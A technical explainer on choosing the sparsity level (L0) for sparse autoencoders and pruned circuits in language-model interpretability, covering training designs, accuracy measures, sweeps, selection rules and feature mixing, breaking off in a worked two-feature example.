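# Choosing a sparsity level for sparse autoencoders and pruned circuits

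## What the sparsity level is and where it is set

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rebuild the internal activations of a larger model from a few active units drawn from a large set. Researchers use SAEs to interpret the larger model, because its activations are long lists of numbers with no evident meaning, while each unit of a good SAE responds to something a person can name. The sparsity level is the number of units that may be active at once, and whoever trains the SAE has to choose it. It affects how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activations and which concepts its units represent. Researchers make a similar choice when they decide how much of a model to cut away to leave a circuit, the subset of the model's parts that they keep as the explanation of one behaviour.

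### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use, this vector has 768 numbers. Many SAEs take their input from the residual stream, a running total that each layer takes as input and adds its output to.

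Most work on SAEs assumes that each concept a model represents, called a feature, corresponds to one direction in activation space. An activation is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by a strength. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

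A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but language models appear to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. They can do so because directions that are almost at right angles interfere only slightly, provided that few are active together. Researchers call this packing superposition. To study it under controlled conditions, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated artificial activations with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, a feature's direction had a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, or an angle of roughly 81 degrees. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the features' firing probabilities, which set the average number of active features at 34 per input. Nobody knows the corresponding number for a real language model, which is much of the reason that choosing a sparsity level is difficult.

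### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE works in two steps. The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from what is left:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $f$ belongs to one latent, and the corresponding column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that latent writes. The columns make up the dictionary, and the number of columns is its width, commonly between sixteen thousand and a million. Training does not guarantee that the latents an SAE learns match features, which are what the model represents.

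Suppose four latents are active for "Canada", with strengths 6, 3, 2 and 1, and all the others are at zero. The reconstruction is then six times the first latent's direction, plus three times the second's, and so on, plus the bias. The SAE's L0 is the number of active latents, 4 for this token, averaged over many tokens, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. A very high L0 would be of little use, because reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

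### How each design sets L0

Early SAEs used the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero, and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' strengths multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the trainer picks. For "Canada" it is $12\lambda$. Halving all four strengths would halve the penalty even though four latents would still be active, so training pushes strengths below their accurate values. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to shrink the penalty, which is to scale the encoder down and the decoder up. This changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents. Trainers usually prevent it by fixing the length of each decoder direction at one.

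With an L1 penalty, the trainer sets $\lambda$ and learns the resulting L0 only after training. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in several languages, used a single $\lambda$ of 0.001 and got L0s from 219 on an Arabic task to 301 on an English one.

TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues scaled to 16 million latents on GPT-4, need no penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. With $k$ at 2, "Canada" would keep the strengths 6 and 3 and lose the others. L0 then equals the $k$ the trainer chose, but every token gets the same number of latents regardless of how much there is to represent, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably suboptimal.

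BatchTopK relaxes that by requiring only the average number of active latents per token to equal $k$. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pool a batch of $n$ tokens and keep the $n \times k$ largest values in the pool. Their trained SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The lowest counts came from the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. So that the SAE can run on a single token without a batch, Bussmann et al. replace the pooled selection after training with a fixed threshold, which is the smallest value kept in a batch, averaged over batches.

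In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own threshold, which is learned during training. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass unchanged. A "noun" latent with a threshold of 0.5 would be active at strength 1, while a latent with a threshold of 2 would be inactive at 1.5. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents. "Canada" has four, so its penalty is $4\lambda$ whatever their strengths, and the penalty does not push training to shrink them. Because this count changes only in jumps, it provides no useful gradient for ordinary training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate a gradient from the values that fall within a narrow window around each threshold. They derive that a threshold stops moving where setting the latent's weakest activations to zero would increase squared error by as much as it reduces the penalty. The weight $\lambda$ is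 therefore the penalty per active latent, in units of squared error.

How many latents a model's activations will "buy" at a given price is hard to predict. Bussmann and colleagues had to find penalty weights that would bring JumpReLU SAEs to the same L0s as their other SAEs:

| L0 wanted | Weight for GPT-2 Small | Weight for Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 32 | 0.0018 | 0.005 |
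| 64 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |

Going from 16 to 64 required dividing the weight by 5 for GPT-2 Small and by 20 for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Searching for the right weight takes a lot of compute and can make comparisons unreliable. Bussmann and colleagues objected that earlier tests of JumpReLU used whichever SAE was closest to the desired sparsity level, and so compared SAEs with noticeably different sparsity.

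Two later methods let the trainer name a target L0 and still keep a threshold for each latent. For a set of SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, replaced the penalty on the count with a penalty on its distance from a target $L_0^\star$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(\|f\|_0 - L_0^\star\right)^2$$

Here $\|f\|_0$ is the number of active latents. With a target of 50, counts of 40 and 60 both incur a penalty of $4\lambda$, so training raises the count when it is below the target and lowers it when it is above. McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty on latents that fire very often, and an aggressive version of it eliminated every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens.

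For SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the penalty as it was and wrote a controller that adjusts its weight during training. After each batch, the controller updates a running average of L0, then raises the weight by at most 0.03% if the average is above the target or lowers it by a similar amount if the average is below. When L0 is already moving towards the target, it makes only a hundredth of the usual adjustment to avoid overshooting. This let them train L1 and JumpReLU SAEs at matched L0s from 15 to 45 and compare designs without the mismatch that Bussmann and colleagues had encountered.

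A user can also change the level after training, within limits. Gao and colleagues ran trained TopK SAEs with different values of $k$. As $k$ increased, squared error kept falling until slightly above the value used in training, then rose substantially, as if the SAE had overfitted to its own sparsity level. Training on two values of $k$ at once fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy at the original $k$.

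### Measuring accuracy

The most direct measure of a reconstruction is the squared error in the loss above, averaged over tokens. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, which can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so researchers usually divide it by the variance of the activations. That gives the unexplained variance, also called normalized error or FVU:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

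A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 is no better than always predicting the average activation. Some papers report explained variance, which is one minus this score.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives measurements for two SAEs of equal width on layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B. The one with an L0 of 38.3 left 22.6% of the variance unexplained, and the one with an L0 of 76.1 left 18.6%. Doubling the number of active latents reduced the unexplained variance by about a sixth. The measured L0 values differ slightly from the release labels, 36 and 70, because L0 depends on the text as well as on the SAE. Unexplained variance also depends on how the activations are prepared. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to the same length before computing the error, and Google's researchers leave out the markers for the start and end of a text, so figures from different papers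 are often not comparable.

Neither squared error nor unexplained variance measures whether the missing part mattered to the model. To measure that, researchers run the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation and record how much worse it predicts the next token. This increase in prediction loss is called the change in model loss, or "delta loss". Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the first of Google's two large releases, found that unexplained variance was roughly the same wherever in a layer they placed the SAE, but delta loss was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream. They suspect this is because all later layers depend on the residual stream, whereas any single component contributes only a small part of it. An unexplained variance of 0.2 can therefore increase the loss much more in one place than in another.

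Some papers convert the change in loss into a percentage by comparing it with the damage done by replacing the activation with zeros. This makes the SAE look better than it is, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues report that their largest SAE scored 98.2% on this scale, but they also calculate that GPT-4, running on that SAE's reconstructions, predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

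### The same choice in a circuit

Pruning a circuit poses the same problem with different measures of sparsity and accuracy. A researcher represents the model's computation as a graph, with components or latents as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and removes whatever contributes little to the behaviour under study. The number of nodes or edges kept replaces L0, and faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, replaces reconstruction accuracy. McDougall and colleagues, for instance, plot how many latents a graph must keep to account for a given share of the total influence on one prediction. The researcher still has to decide how large a share is enough.

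### What the published suites chose

Few users train their own SAEs. Most download one, so they can choose only among the sparsity levels already trained. Lieberum and colleagues varied the penalty weight and published SAEs with several L0s for each location in the Gemma 2 models, more than 2,000 SAEs in all. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, uses a $k$ of 50 or 100 throughout, although the largest model has more than fifteen times as many parameters as the smallest. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the SAEs with $k$ at 50 have 32 thousand latents and those with $k$ at 100 have 128 thousand, so a user who compares them cannot separate the effects of sparsity and width.

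In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues list target L0s of 10 and 100 for SAEs on every layer, and of 10, 50 and 150 for SAEs on four selected layers of each model. The model card for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* gives bands with names instead of single targets. The two descriptions fit together as follows:

| Name | Band on the model card | Targets in the paper that fall inside it |
|---|---|---|
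| Small | 10–20 | 10 (all layers and selected layers) |
| Medium | 30–60 | 50 (selected layers only) |
| Large | 60–150 | 100 (all layers), 150 (selected layers) |

The release team has also given the large band as 90–150. No listed target lies between 60 and 90, so the large band contains the same SAEs either way. The width of the bands may mean that targets varied a little between layers, or that L0 ended up near its target but not exactly on it, since a quadratic penalty only pushes L0 toward the target. Each SAE's configuration file records its exact L0, and anyone reporting results should quote that figure rather than the name.

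Google recommends medium L0 and a width of 64 or 256 thousand for most tasks, though it says the best setting may vary with the use. Medium SAEs exist only for the four selected layers, so a researcher who needs every layer, for example to trace a circuit through the whole model, has to choose between an L0 of 10 and one of 100. In the paper's own tests on Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that higher L0s gave better reconstructions with no significant effect on how well an automated grader could interpret the latents, so those two measures alone favor the large setting over the medium one.

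### A preference or a correct value

Advice of this kind assumes that accuracy trades off against sparsity, that every L0 is a legitimate compromise, and that the user can pick one to suit the task. The standard way of comparing SAE designs, which plots reconstruction error against L0 and looks for the lowest curve, rests on the same assumptions. People who hold this view do accept an upper limit on L0, because a dense SAE explains nothing.

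Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value. If an activation is the sum of some number of features, an SAE that is allowed fewer active latents than that cannot give each feature its own latent. They hold that the SAE then learns incorrect latents that mix several concepts, and conclude that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse. If they are right, a user who chooses a very sparse SAE for its tidiness gets worse latents, whatever the task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, also assume that a proper setting exists, and call finding it for TopK and BatchTopK an unsolved problem.

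The disagreement depends partly on whether real activations contain a definite number of features. Activations in SynthSAEBench do, by construction. Its features form hierarchies in which "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" only when "animal" is, so one retriever counts as three active features. Whether a language model stores three separate directions in such a case or one has to be tested on that model, and the correct L0 would depend on the answer. The number of active features also seems to change from token to token, since Bussmann and colleagues' SAE used as few as one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. A correct L0, if there is one, would therefore be an average over a particular body of text, and an SAE could match that average while using too many latents on some tokens and too few on others.

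## Running a sweep and choosing a point on the sparsity–reconstruction frontier

A sweep is a set of SAEs that differ only in L0. Plotting their unexplained variance against L0 shows how much reconstruction worsens as the SAEs get sparser. The curve usually falls smoothly, so choosing a point on it also requires a rule. Reasonable rules lead to different L0s for the same curve.

### Setting up the sweep

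Everything other than L0 has to stay fixed, including the model, layer, dictionary width, training text and number of training tokens. Width matters because a wider dictionary can rebuild activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, gives an extreme case. An SAE of infinite width could in theory rebuild every activation perfectly with one active latent, but a researcher would learn nothing about the model from it.

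The training runs must all be the same length but need not be very long. Karvonen and colleagues scored SAEs with 16 thousand latents at several stages of training, up to 500 million tokens. Many scores were close to their final values by 50 million tokens and improved only slowly after that. Larger dictionaries may need more tokens.

The L0 values should be evenly spaced on a log scale, for example by doubling. Seven linearly spaced values from 10 to 640 would be 105 apart, so only one would fall below 100, where unexplained variance changes fastest. Karvonen and colleagues recommend L0s between 20 and 200 for testing a new method, though they trained their own SAEs at L0s from 20 to about 1,000.

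Designs other than TopK can miss their target L0s. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tested transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict a model component's output rather than reconstruct its input. Its JumpReLU transcoders used the same kind of quadratic penalty as Gemma Scope 2. That penalty shrinks to zero as L0 nears the target, so the reconstruction loss outweighed it and L0 stalled above the target. Pushing L0 down faster killed many latents, meaning they stopped firing on any input. Finding a workable penalty weight took repeated training runs.

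*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) changes the training of a TopK-style SAE so that it reconstructs well with any number of active latents up to a maximum. A user can then plot a whole sparsity–reconstruction curve from one SAE, which takes less compute than training a separate SAE for each point. However, all points on that curve share one dictionary, so the curve cannot show how the latents' directions would have differed if the SAE had been trained for another L0 from the start.

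Each L0 needs several random seeds, because runs that differ only in their seed can give different results, and how much they differ depends on the SAE design. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran three seeds each of TopK and of their own design, the adaptive elastic net, on Pythia 70M, a small open model. At an L0 of about 32, unexplained variance ranged from 0.240 to 0.241 for TopK and from 0.241 to 0.304 for the adaptive elastic net. Doubling TopK's L0 from 16 to 32 lowered unexplained variance by 0.08. One seed per L0 would therefore give a usable reconstruction curve for TopK, but for the adaptive elastic net, variation between seeds could hide most of the effect of doubling L0.

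Training several seeds at each L0 multiplies the compute a sweep needs. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five seeds at each L0, and each SAE took 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. At that speed, a sweep of seven L0s with five seeds each would take about 9 to 12 hours. Training SAEs on a real language model also requires computing the model's activations, which adds time.

The last step is to measure L0 and unexplained variance on text that the SAEs did not see in training. In *Aligned Training*, for example, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) trained on one text dataset, The Pile, and evaluated on another, OpenWebText. The SAE must run exactly as it will in use. A BatchTopK transcoder in *Cross-Layer TopK* had an L0 of 360 and left 27.0% of the variance unexplained when it selected latents across a batch, as in training. With the fixed thresholds that replace batch selection after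 training, its L0 fell to 289 and its unexplained variance rose to 29.0%, so using the L0 from the training log would have put this point in the wrong place on the curve.

### Discarding dominated settings

Let $u(L)$ be the unexplained variance at an L0 of $L$, averaged over seeds. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one:

$$L_a \le L_b \quad\text{and}\quad u_a \le u_b, \quad\text{with at least one strict inequality}$$

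A trainer who cares only about sparsity and reconstruction can drop every dominated setting. The remaining settings make up the frontier, also called the Pareto frontier.

Two designs can be compared at different L0s if one dominates the other, meaning it is both sparser and more accurate. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the JumpReLU transcoder ended with an L0 of 452 and left 32.2% of the variance unexplained. The BatchTopK transcoder with fixed thresholds had an L0 of 289 and left 29.0% unexplained, so it dominates. If the JumpReLU transcoder had been more accurate, neither would have dominated, and the comparison would have needed another run at a matched L0.

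Researchers can rank training methods by comparing their frontiers at the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues found clear differences below an L0 of 100, where BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, with ReLU last. Between 100 and 500, most designs performed about equally well, though ReLU was still behind. A ranking at one L0 may therefore not hold at another.

Dominance is much less useful for choosing L0 within one design, because an SAE with more active latents almost always reconstructs better. In the following invented sweep, every setting is on the frontier:

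| L0 | Unexplained variance | Probe F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.770 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.790 |
| 40 | 0.27 | 0.808 |
| 80 | 0.21 | 0.820 |
| 160 | 0.16 | 0.828 |
| 320 | 0.12 | 0.826 |
| 640 | 0.09 | 0.812 |

The numbers are made up to show how the rules work. The last column shows how well a simple classifier can detect a labelled concept from the latents, and only the one-standard-error rule uses it.

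### Accuracy floors and sparsity budgets

An accuracy floor fixes the worst reconstruction the user will accept and then takes the sparsest SAE that meets it. With $\varepsilon$ as the largest acceptable unexplained variance, the rule is

$$L^\star = \min\{L : u(L) \le \varepsilon\}$$

In the invented sweep, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 selects the SAE with an L0 of 80, since the SAE at 40 leaves 0.27 unexplained. Tightening $\varepsilon$ to 0.20 selects the SAE at 160. No SAE in the sweep is accurate enough to meet an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05.

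A sparsity budget works the other way round. The user fixes the largest acceptable L0, $B$, and takes the most accurate SAE within it:

$$L^\star = \arg\min_{L \le B} u(L)$$

A budget of 100 gives 80, and a budget of 50 gives 40. This suits a user whose limit comes from outside the sweep, such as how many latents an analyst can read per token.

Both rules are cases of the $\varepsilon$-constraint method, which people in other fields use to balance conflicting goals. *Multi-Criteria Inverse Robustness in Radiotherapy Planning Using Semidefinite Programming* defines it as bounding every objective except one and optimising that one. According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), the bounds may leave no solution, as with the $\varepsilon$ of 0.05.

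Justifying the bound is the hard part. Bounds of 0.25 and 0.20 both sound reasonable, but one gives twice the L0 of the other. A bound on the increase in prediction loss is easier to defend, because the same unexplained variance can harm predictions more in some parts of a model than in others. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) reports that replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia 70M with an SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, from 25 to 40. This is an increase of 0.47 in prediction loss. A user who could not accept so large an increase would set the bound below 0.47 and look for a denser or better SAE.

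### Weighted sums

A weighted sum puts a price on each active latent and picks the SAE with the lowest total cost:

$$L^\star = \arg\min_L \left[u(L) + \lambda L\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the extra unexplained variance the user would accept to have one fewer active latent. When $\lambda$ is 0.001, the objective is 0.31, 0.29 and 0.32 for the invented SAEs with L0s of 40, 80 and 160, and higher for the others, so the rule selects an L0 of 80. When $\lambda$ is 0.0005, it selects 160.

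The slope of the curve sets the boundaries between these choices. Going from 80 to 160 latents reduces unexplained variance by 0.05, or 0.000625 per added latent. Going from 40 to 80 reduces it by 0.0015 per added latent. The rule therefore gives 80 for any $\lambda$ between 0.000625 and 0.0015. This range is fairly wide, but few users would know in advance whether their own $\lambda$ lies inside it.

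Training with a JumpReLU penalty already minimizes a weighted sum of reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. A trainer who fixes the penalty weight and accepts the resulting L0 has therefore used that sum to choose a point on the frontier, without comparing it to other points.

The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria are standard ways to penalize extra parameters. Both measure error as minus twice the log of a model's maximum likelihood. For each parameter, the Akaike criterion adds 2 and the Bayesian criterion adds the log of the number of data points. Morgado, Martino and San Millán-Castillo (2023), in *Universal and Automatic Elbow Detection for Learning the Effective Number of Components*, point out that these penalties come from probabilistic assumptions and often work well only in specific settings. Neither penalty carries over to an SAE sweep that measures error as unexplained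 variance, because unexplained variance is not a likelihood.

Minimizing a weighted sum of the two measures, with positive weights, never picks a dominated setting. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* proves this by contradiction. If another setting dominated the chosen one, it would be no worse on either measure and better on at least one, so its weighted sum would be lower and the chosen setting would not have the lowest sum. But a frontier can include settings that no choice of positive weights selects.

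Suppose the invented SAE at 160 had left 0.19 unexplained instead of 0.16. It would still be on the frontier, because it would be more accurate than the SAE at 80 and sparser than the one at 320. But no $\lambda$ would select it, because it would beat the SAE at 80 only with $\lambda$ below 0.00025 and the one at 320 only with $\lambda$ above 0.00044. Choosing the sparsest SAE that leaves at most 0.20 unexplained would, however, select it.

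This happens wherever a frontier bulges away from the corner where both measures are good. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that a weighted sum can select only the two end points of a frontier that bulges this way throughout, and calls the method problematic when the frontier's shape is unknown. Trying more weights does not help, according to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*. The frontier from an SAE sweep usually curves toward that corner overall, but one poorly trained SAE can create a local bulge away from it.

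### The knee

People often look for the knee of a curve, where it bends from steep to flat, because beyond it extra latents seem to buy little. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) defines a knee as a point on the frontier where a small improvement in any objective makes at least one other much worse. A common way to find one is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve and take the point that lies farthest below it. If the sweep runs from $L_1$ to $L_n$, the rule is

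$$L^\star = \arg\max_L \left[u(L_1) - \frac{u(L_1)-u(L_n)}{L_n-L_1}\,(L-L_1) - u(L)\right]$$

The first two terms give the height of the line at $L$. The distances in the invented sweep are:

| L0 | Linear axis | Log axis | Linear axis without the 640 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.070 |
| 40 | 0.134 | 0.040 | 0.121 |
| 80 | 0.173 | **0.045** | **0.142** |
| 160 | **0.181** | 0.040 | 0.115 |
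| 320 | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 640 | 0 | 0 | – |

The knee is at an L0 of 160 on a linear axis and 80 on a log axis. Dropping the 640 run moves the linear-axis knee to 80, even though the SAEs at 80 and 160 are unchanged.

Morgado and colleagues explain why the range matters. The height of the line is a constant minus a fixed amount per latent, so making the distance as large as possible is the same as making $u(L) + \lambda L$ as small as possible, where

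$$\lambda = \frac{u(L_1)-u(L_n)}{L_n-L_1}$$

Picking the knee amounts to using a weighted sum whose weight depends on where the sweep begins and ends. For the full invented sweep, the weight is 0.33 divided by 630, or 0.00052, which falls in the range that gives 160. Without the 640 run, it is 0.30 divided by 310, or 0.00097, which gives 80. Because it uses a weighted sum, the knee rule can also miss the same frontier points that a weighted sum misses.

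Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, found the same sensitivity when choosing the number of clusters in a dataset, where this kind of rule is common. The pyclustering library's implementation measures distance from the line between the end points. On data with three overlapping clusters, it returned three when the sweep stopped at 10 clusters and five when the sweep went up to 25. On data with 25 clusters, it returned 8 or 10. It also returned four or five clusters for uniformly random data, which had none, because any curve that sags below the line has a point farthest below it.

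Schubert also objected that the result seems to depend on how the axes are scaled. Morgado and colleagues show that multiplying either axis by a constant doesn't change the point chosen by this particular rule, so unexplained variance can be reported as a fraction or a percentage. Taking the log of L0 can change the chosen point, because it stretches the sparse end of the axis and compresses the dense end.

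One way to remove the dependence on range is to use fixed end points. Schubert suggests this for clustering, where the error is always zero once every data point has its own cluster. Similarly, an SAE's unexplained variance is 1 with no active latents and can reach 0 with about as many active latents as there are dimensions. With a line between those points, an extra active latent is worth adding only if it reduces unexplained variance by at least one divided by the number of dimensions. For the invented sweep, that gives an L0 of 80 in a model with 768 dimensions and 160 in a model with 2,304. The choice no longer changes when someone adds or drops a run, although using a linear axis is still a convention.

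### A curve with no knee

In one of the early papers to train SAEs on language models, Cunningham and colleagues varied the weight of the L1 penalty and consistently got a smooth curve with no "bump" or "knee". They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts, but said that confirming it would take many more experiments.

If each activation contained, say, 50 features, unexplained variance should fall quickly up to an L0 of 50 and then flatten. But the curve could also be smooth because the number of features varies between tokens. If some tokens ran out of features at an L0 of 10 and others at 200, averaging over them would blur the bend. The L1 penalty also makes feature strengths inaccurate, which adds an error that changes with the penalty weight. The lack of a clear bend is therefore stronger evidence against every token having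 the same number of features than against there being a correct average number.

The invented sweep is just as smooth. Each doubling of L0 removes 0.01 less unexplained variance than the one before, yet the knee rule still returns an answer. A trainer who reports a knee should therefore also show the curve, so that readers can see whether it bends sharply.

If a sweep has no clear bend, an accuracy floor or a budget is a better way to choose a point, because the user can give a reason for it and set it before seeing the results. Reporting the points chosen at two or three nearby floors also shows readers how much the exact figure matters.

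### When a method improves the frontier

Papers on new training methods regularly report better frontiers, which can change the L0 that a rule selects. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), Yin, Townsend and colleagues took trained SAEs, replaced the encoder's fixed function with an adjustable ratio of two polynomials, and continued training at the original L0. This lowered squared error in 47 of 51 SAEs for the model Pythia-160m, left it unchanged in three and raised it slightly in one.

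The gains were large for ReLU SAEs and small for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. For one ReLU SAE with an L0 of 122, error fell from 2.60 to 1.69. Extra training alone could not explain the drop, because the same training with the polynomials frozen reduced it only to 2.54. For a TopK SAE with an L0 of 160, error fell from 1.30 to 1.24.

Yin and colleagues found that the absolute amount of error removed was roughly the same across L0s. An improvement like this can change the L0 that an accuracy floor selects. If every SAE in the invented sweep left 0.03 less unexplained, a floor of 0.25 would give an L0 of 40 instead of 80. The weighted sum and the knee would still give the same L0s, because subtracting a constant from the whole curve does not change its slope.

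Brzozowski and Chung tie each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction by requiring the product of the two to equal one. They report that this improved reconstruction for ReLU SAEs on two models, at three widths and four sparsity levels. Results were mixed on a SAEBench test that removes a misleading association from a classifier by switching off a few latents. For Gemma 2 2B, standard training did slightly better on this test at L0s up to about 110, and the new method did better above that. At an L0 of 50, a user would have gained reconstruction accuracy but done slightly worse on the test.

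Claims from separate papers are hard to combine. Two earlier methods were each reported to need about half as many active latents as a ReLU SAE, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody has compared them under matched conditions or tested whether their gains are additive. The survey also warns that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not establish that an SAE has learned the right dictionary.

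In a small experiment, two SAE designs differed widely in reconstruction error but much less in feature recovery. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained L1 and TopK SAEs on artificial activations with 32 known features. At L0s of about 9 to 13, TopK's reconstruction error was roughly ten times lower, but the share of known features recovered declined along a similar curve for both designs. The activations had only eight dimensions, so these SAEs were far denser, relative to the space, than any that researchers use on language models.

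On real models, Chaudhry and colleagues found that the design with the better reconstruction used its dictionary less evenly. Their adaptive elastic net penalises rarely used latents more heavily and adds a penalty on squared strengths. They compared it with TopK at an L0 of about 128:

| Measure | TopK, Pythia 70M | Elastic net, Pythia 70M | TopK, Llama 3.1 8B | Elastic net, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
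| Unexplained variance | 0.096 | 0.146 | 0.344 | 0.531 |
| Latents that never fired | 12.0% | 3.1% | 80.3% | 39.3% |

On Pythia 70M, the most active tenth of TopK's latents accounted for 86% of all activation strength, compared with 48% for the elastic net. TopK also learned some latents that were nearly copies of each other. The most similar pair had a cosine of 0.99 on Pythia at an L0 of 32, and 1.00 on Llama at every L0 tested. Judged by the frontier alone, TopK is clearly better, but four-fifths of its latents on Llama were inactive.

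The comparison is somewhat unfair to TopK, because Chaudhry and colleagues trained every SAE without the additional loss that normally keeps TopK latents from dying. They also did not test whether people could interpret the latents more easily. Their evidence on redundancy is mixed. At the 90th percentile of similarity, TopK's latents were less alike than the elastic net's on Pythia but more alike on Llama, and Chaudhry and colleagues treat high similarity as good for one model and bad for the other.

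An SAE that reconstructs well at a given sparsity may not have the best latents. In SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the best latents in Matryoshka SAEs, even though these SAEs reconstructed poorly. Matryoshka SAEs train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. Karvonen and colleagues saw the same pattern on Gemma 2 2B and call the frontier "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE. In a toy model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that an SAE with fewer active latents than there are active features can reconstruct better than one with the correct features, so the sparse end of a sweep needs particular caution.

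## Why the best reconstruction can come from the wrong features

An SAE can lower its reconstruction error by learning a model's features more accurately, or by learning latents whose directions each combine parts of several features. In *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the second outcome feature mixing. They argue that training produces it whenever the SAE's L0 is below the true L0, the average number of features active per input. They study it in artificial data, where they can set the true L0.

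The wrong features can give the best reconstruction because reconstruction is scored by squared error. An SAE with too few active latents has to leave some features out of each reconstruction, and a latent that partly covers two features can leave less error than one that covers a single feature exactly.

### Two features and one active latent

The smallest case has two features whose directions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are at right angles. Feature 1 fires alone on 40% of inputs, both features fire on another 40%, and neither fires on the remaining 20%. Each has strength 1 when it fires. The average number of active features is therefore 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2. The SAE has two latents, but only one may be active at a time, so its L0 is too low.

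Assume also that the SAE has no biases and that its weights are tied, which means that each latent uses the same direction $l$, of length one, to read the input and to write the reconstruction. The squared error on an input $x$ is then

$$\|x\|^2 - (l\cdot x)^2$$

With the correct dictionary, one latent points along $f_1$ and the other along $f_2$. The SAE rebuilds feature 1 perfectly when that feature fires alone. When both features fire, the SAE can rebuild only one of them, which gives an error of 1. The expected error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

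Now tilt the first latent towards feature 2 and leave the second where it is:

$$l_1 = \frac{\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}}$$

An $\alpha$ of 1 is the correct latent, and an $\alpha$ of 0.5 is an equal blend. As long as $\alpha$ is between 0.5 and 1, the first latent is the active one on both kinds of input, and the expected error is

$$0.4\,\frac{(1-\alpha)^2 + (1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}$$

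The first term in the numerator comes from inputs with feature 1 alone, which the tilted latent no longer fits exactly. The second comes from inputs with both features, which the latent now fits better. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha^2 + \alpha - 1 = 0$, so the best mixing weight is about 0.618.

The second latent is now idle, because feature 2 never fires alone. If training can move it too, it can point halfway between the features and stand for "both". The first latent can then go back to $f_1$, and the error disappears:

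| Directions of the two latents | Error, feature 1 alone | Error, both features | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ (correct) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
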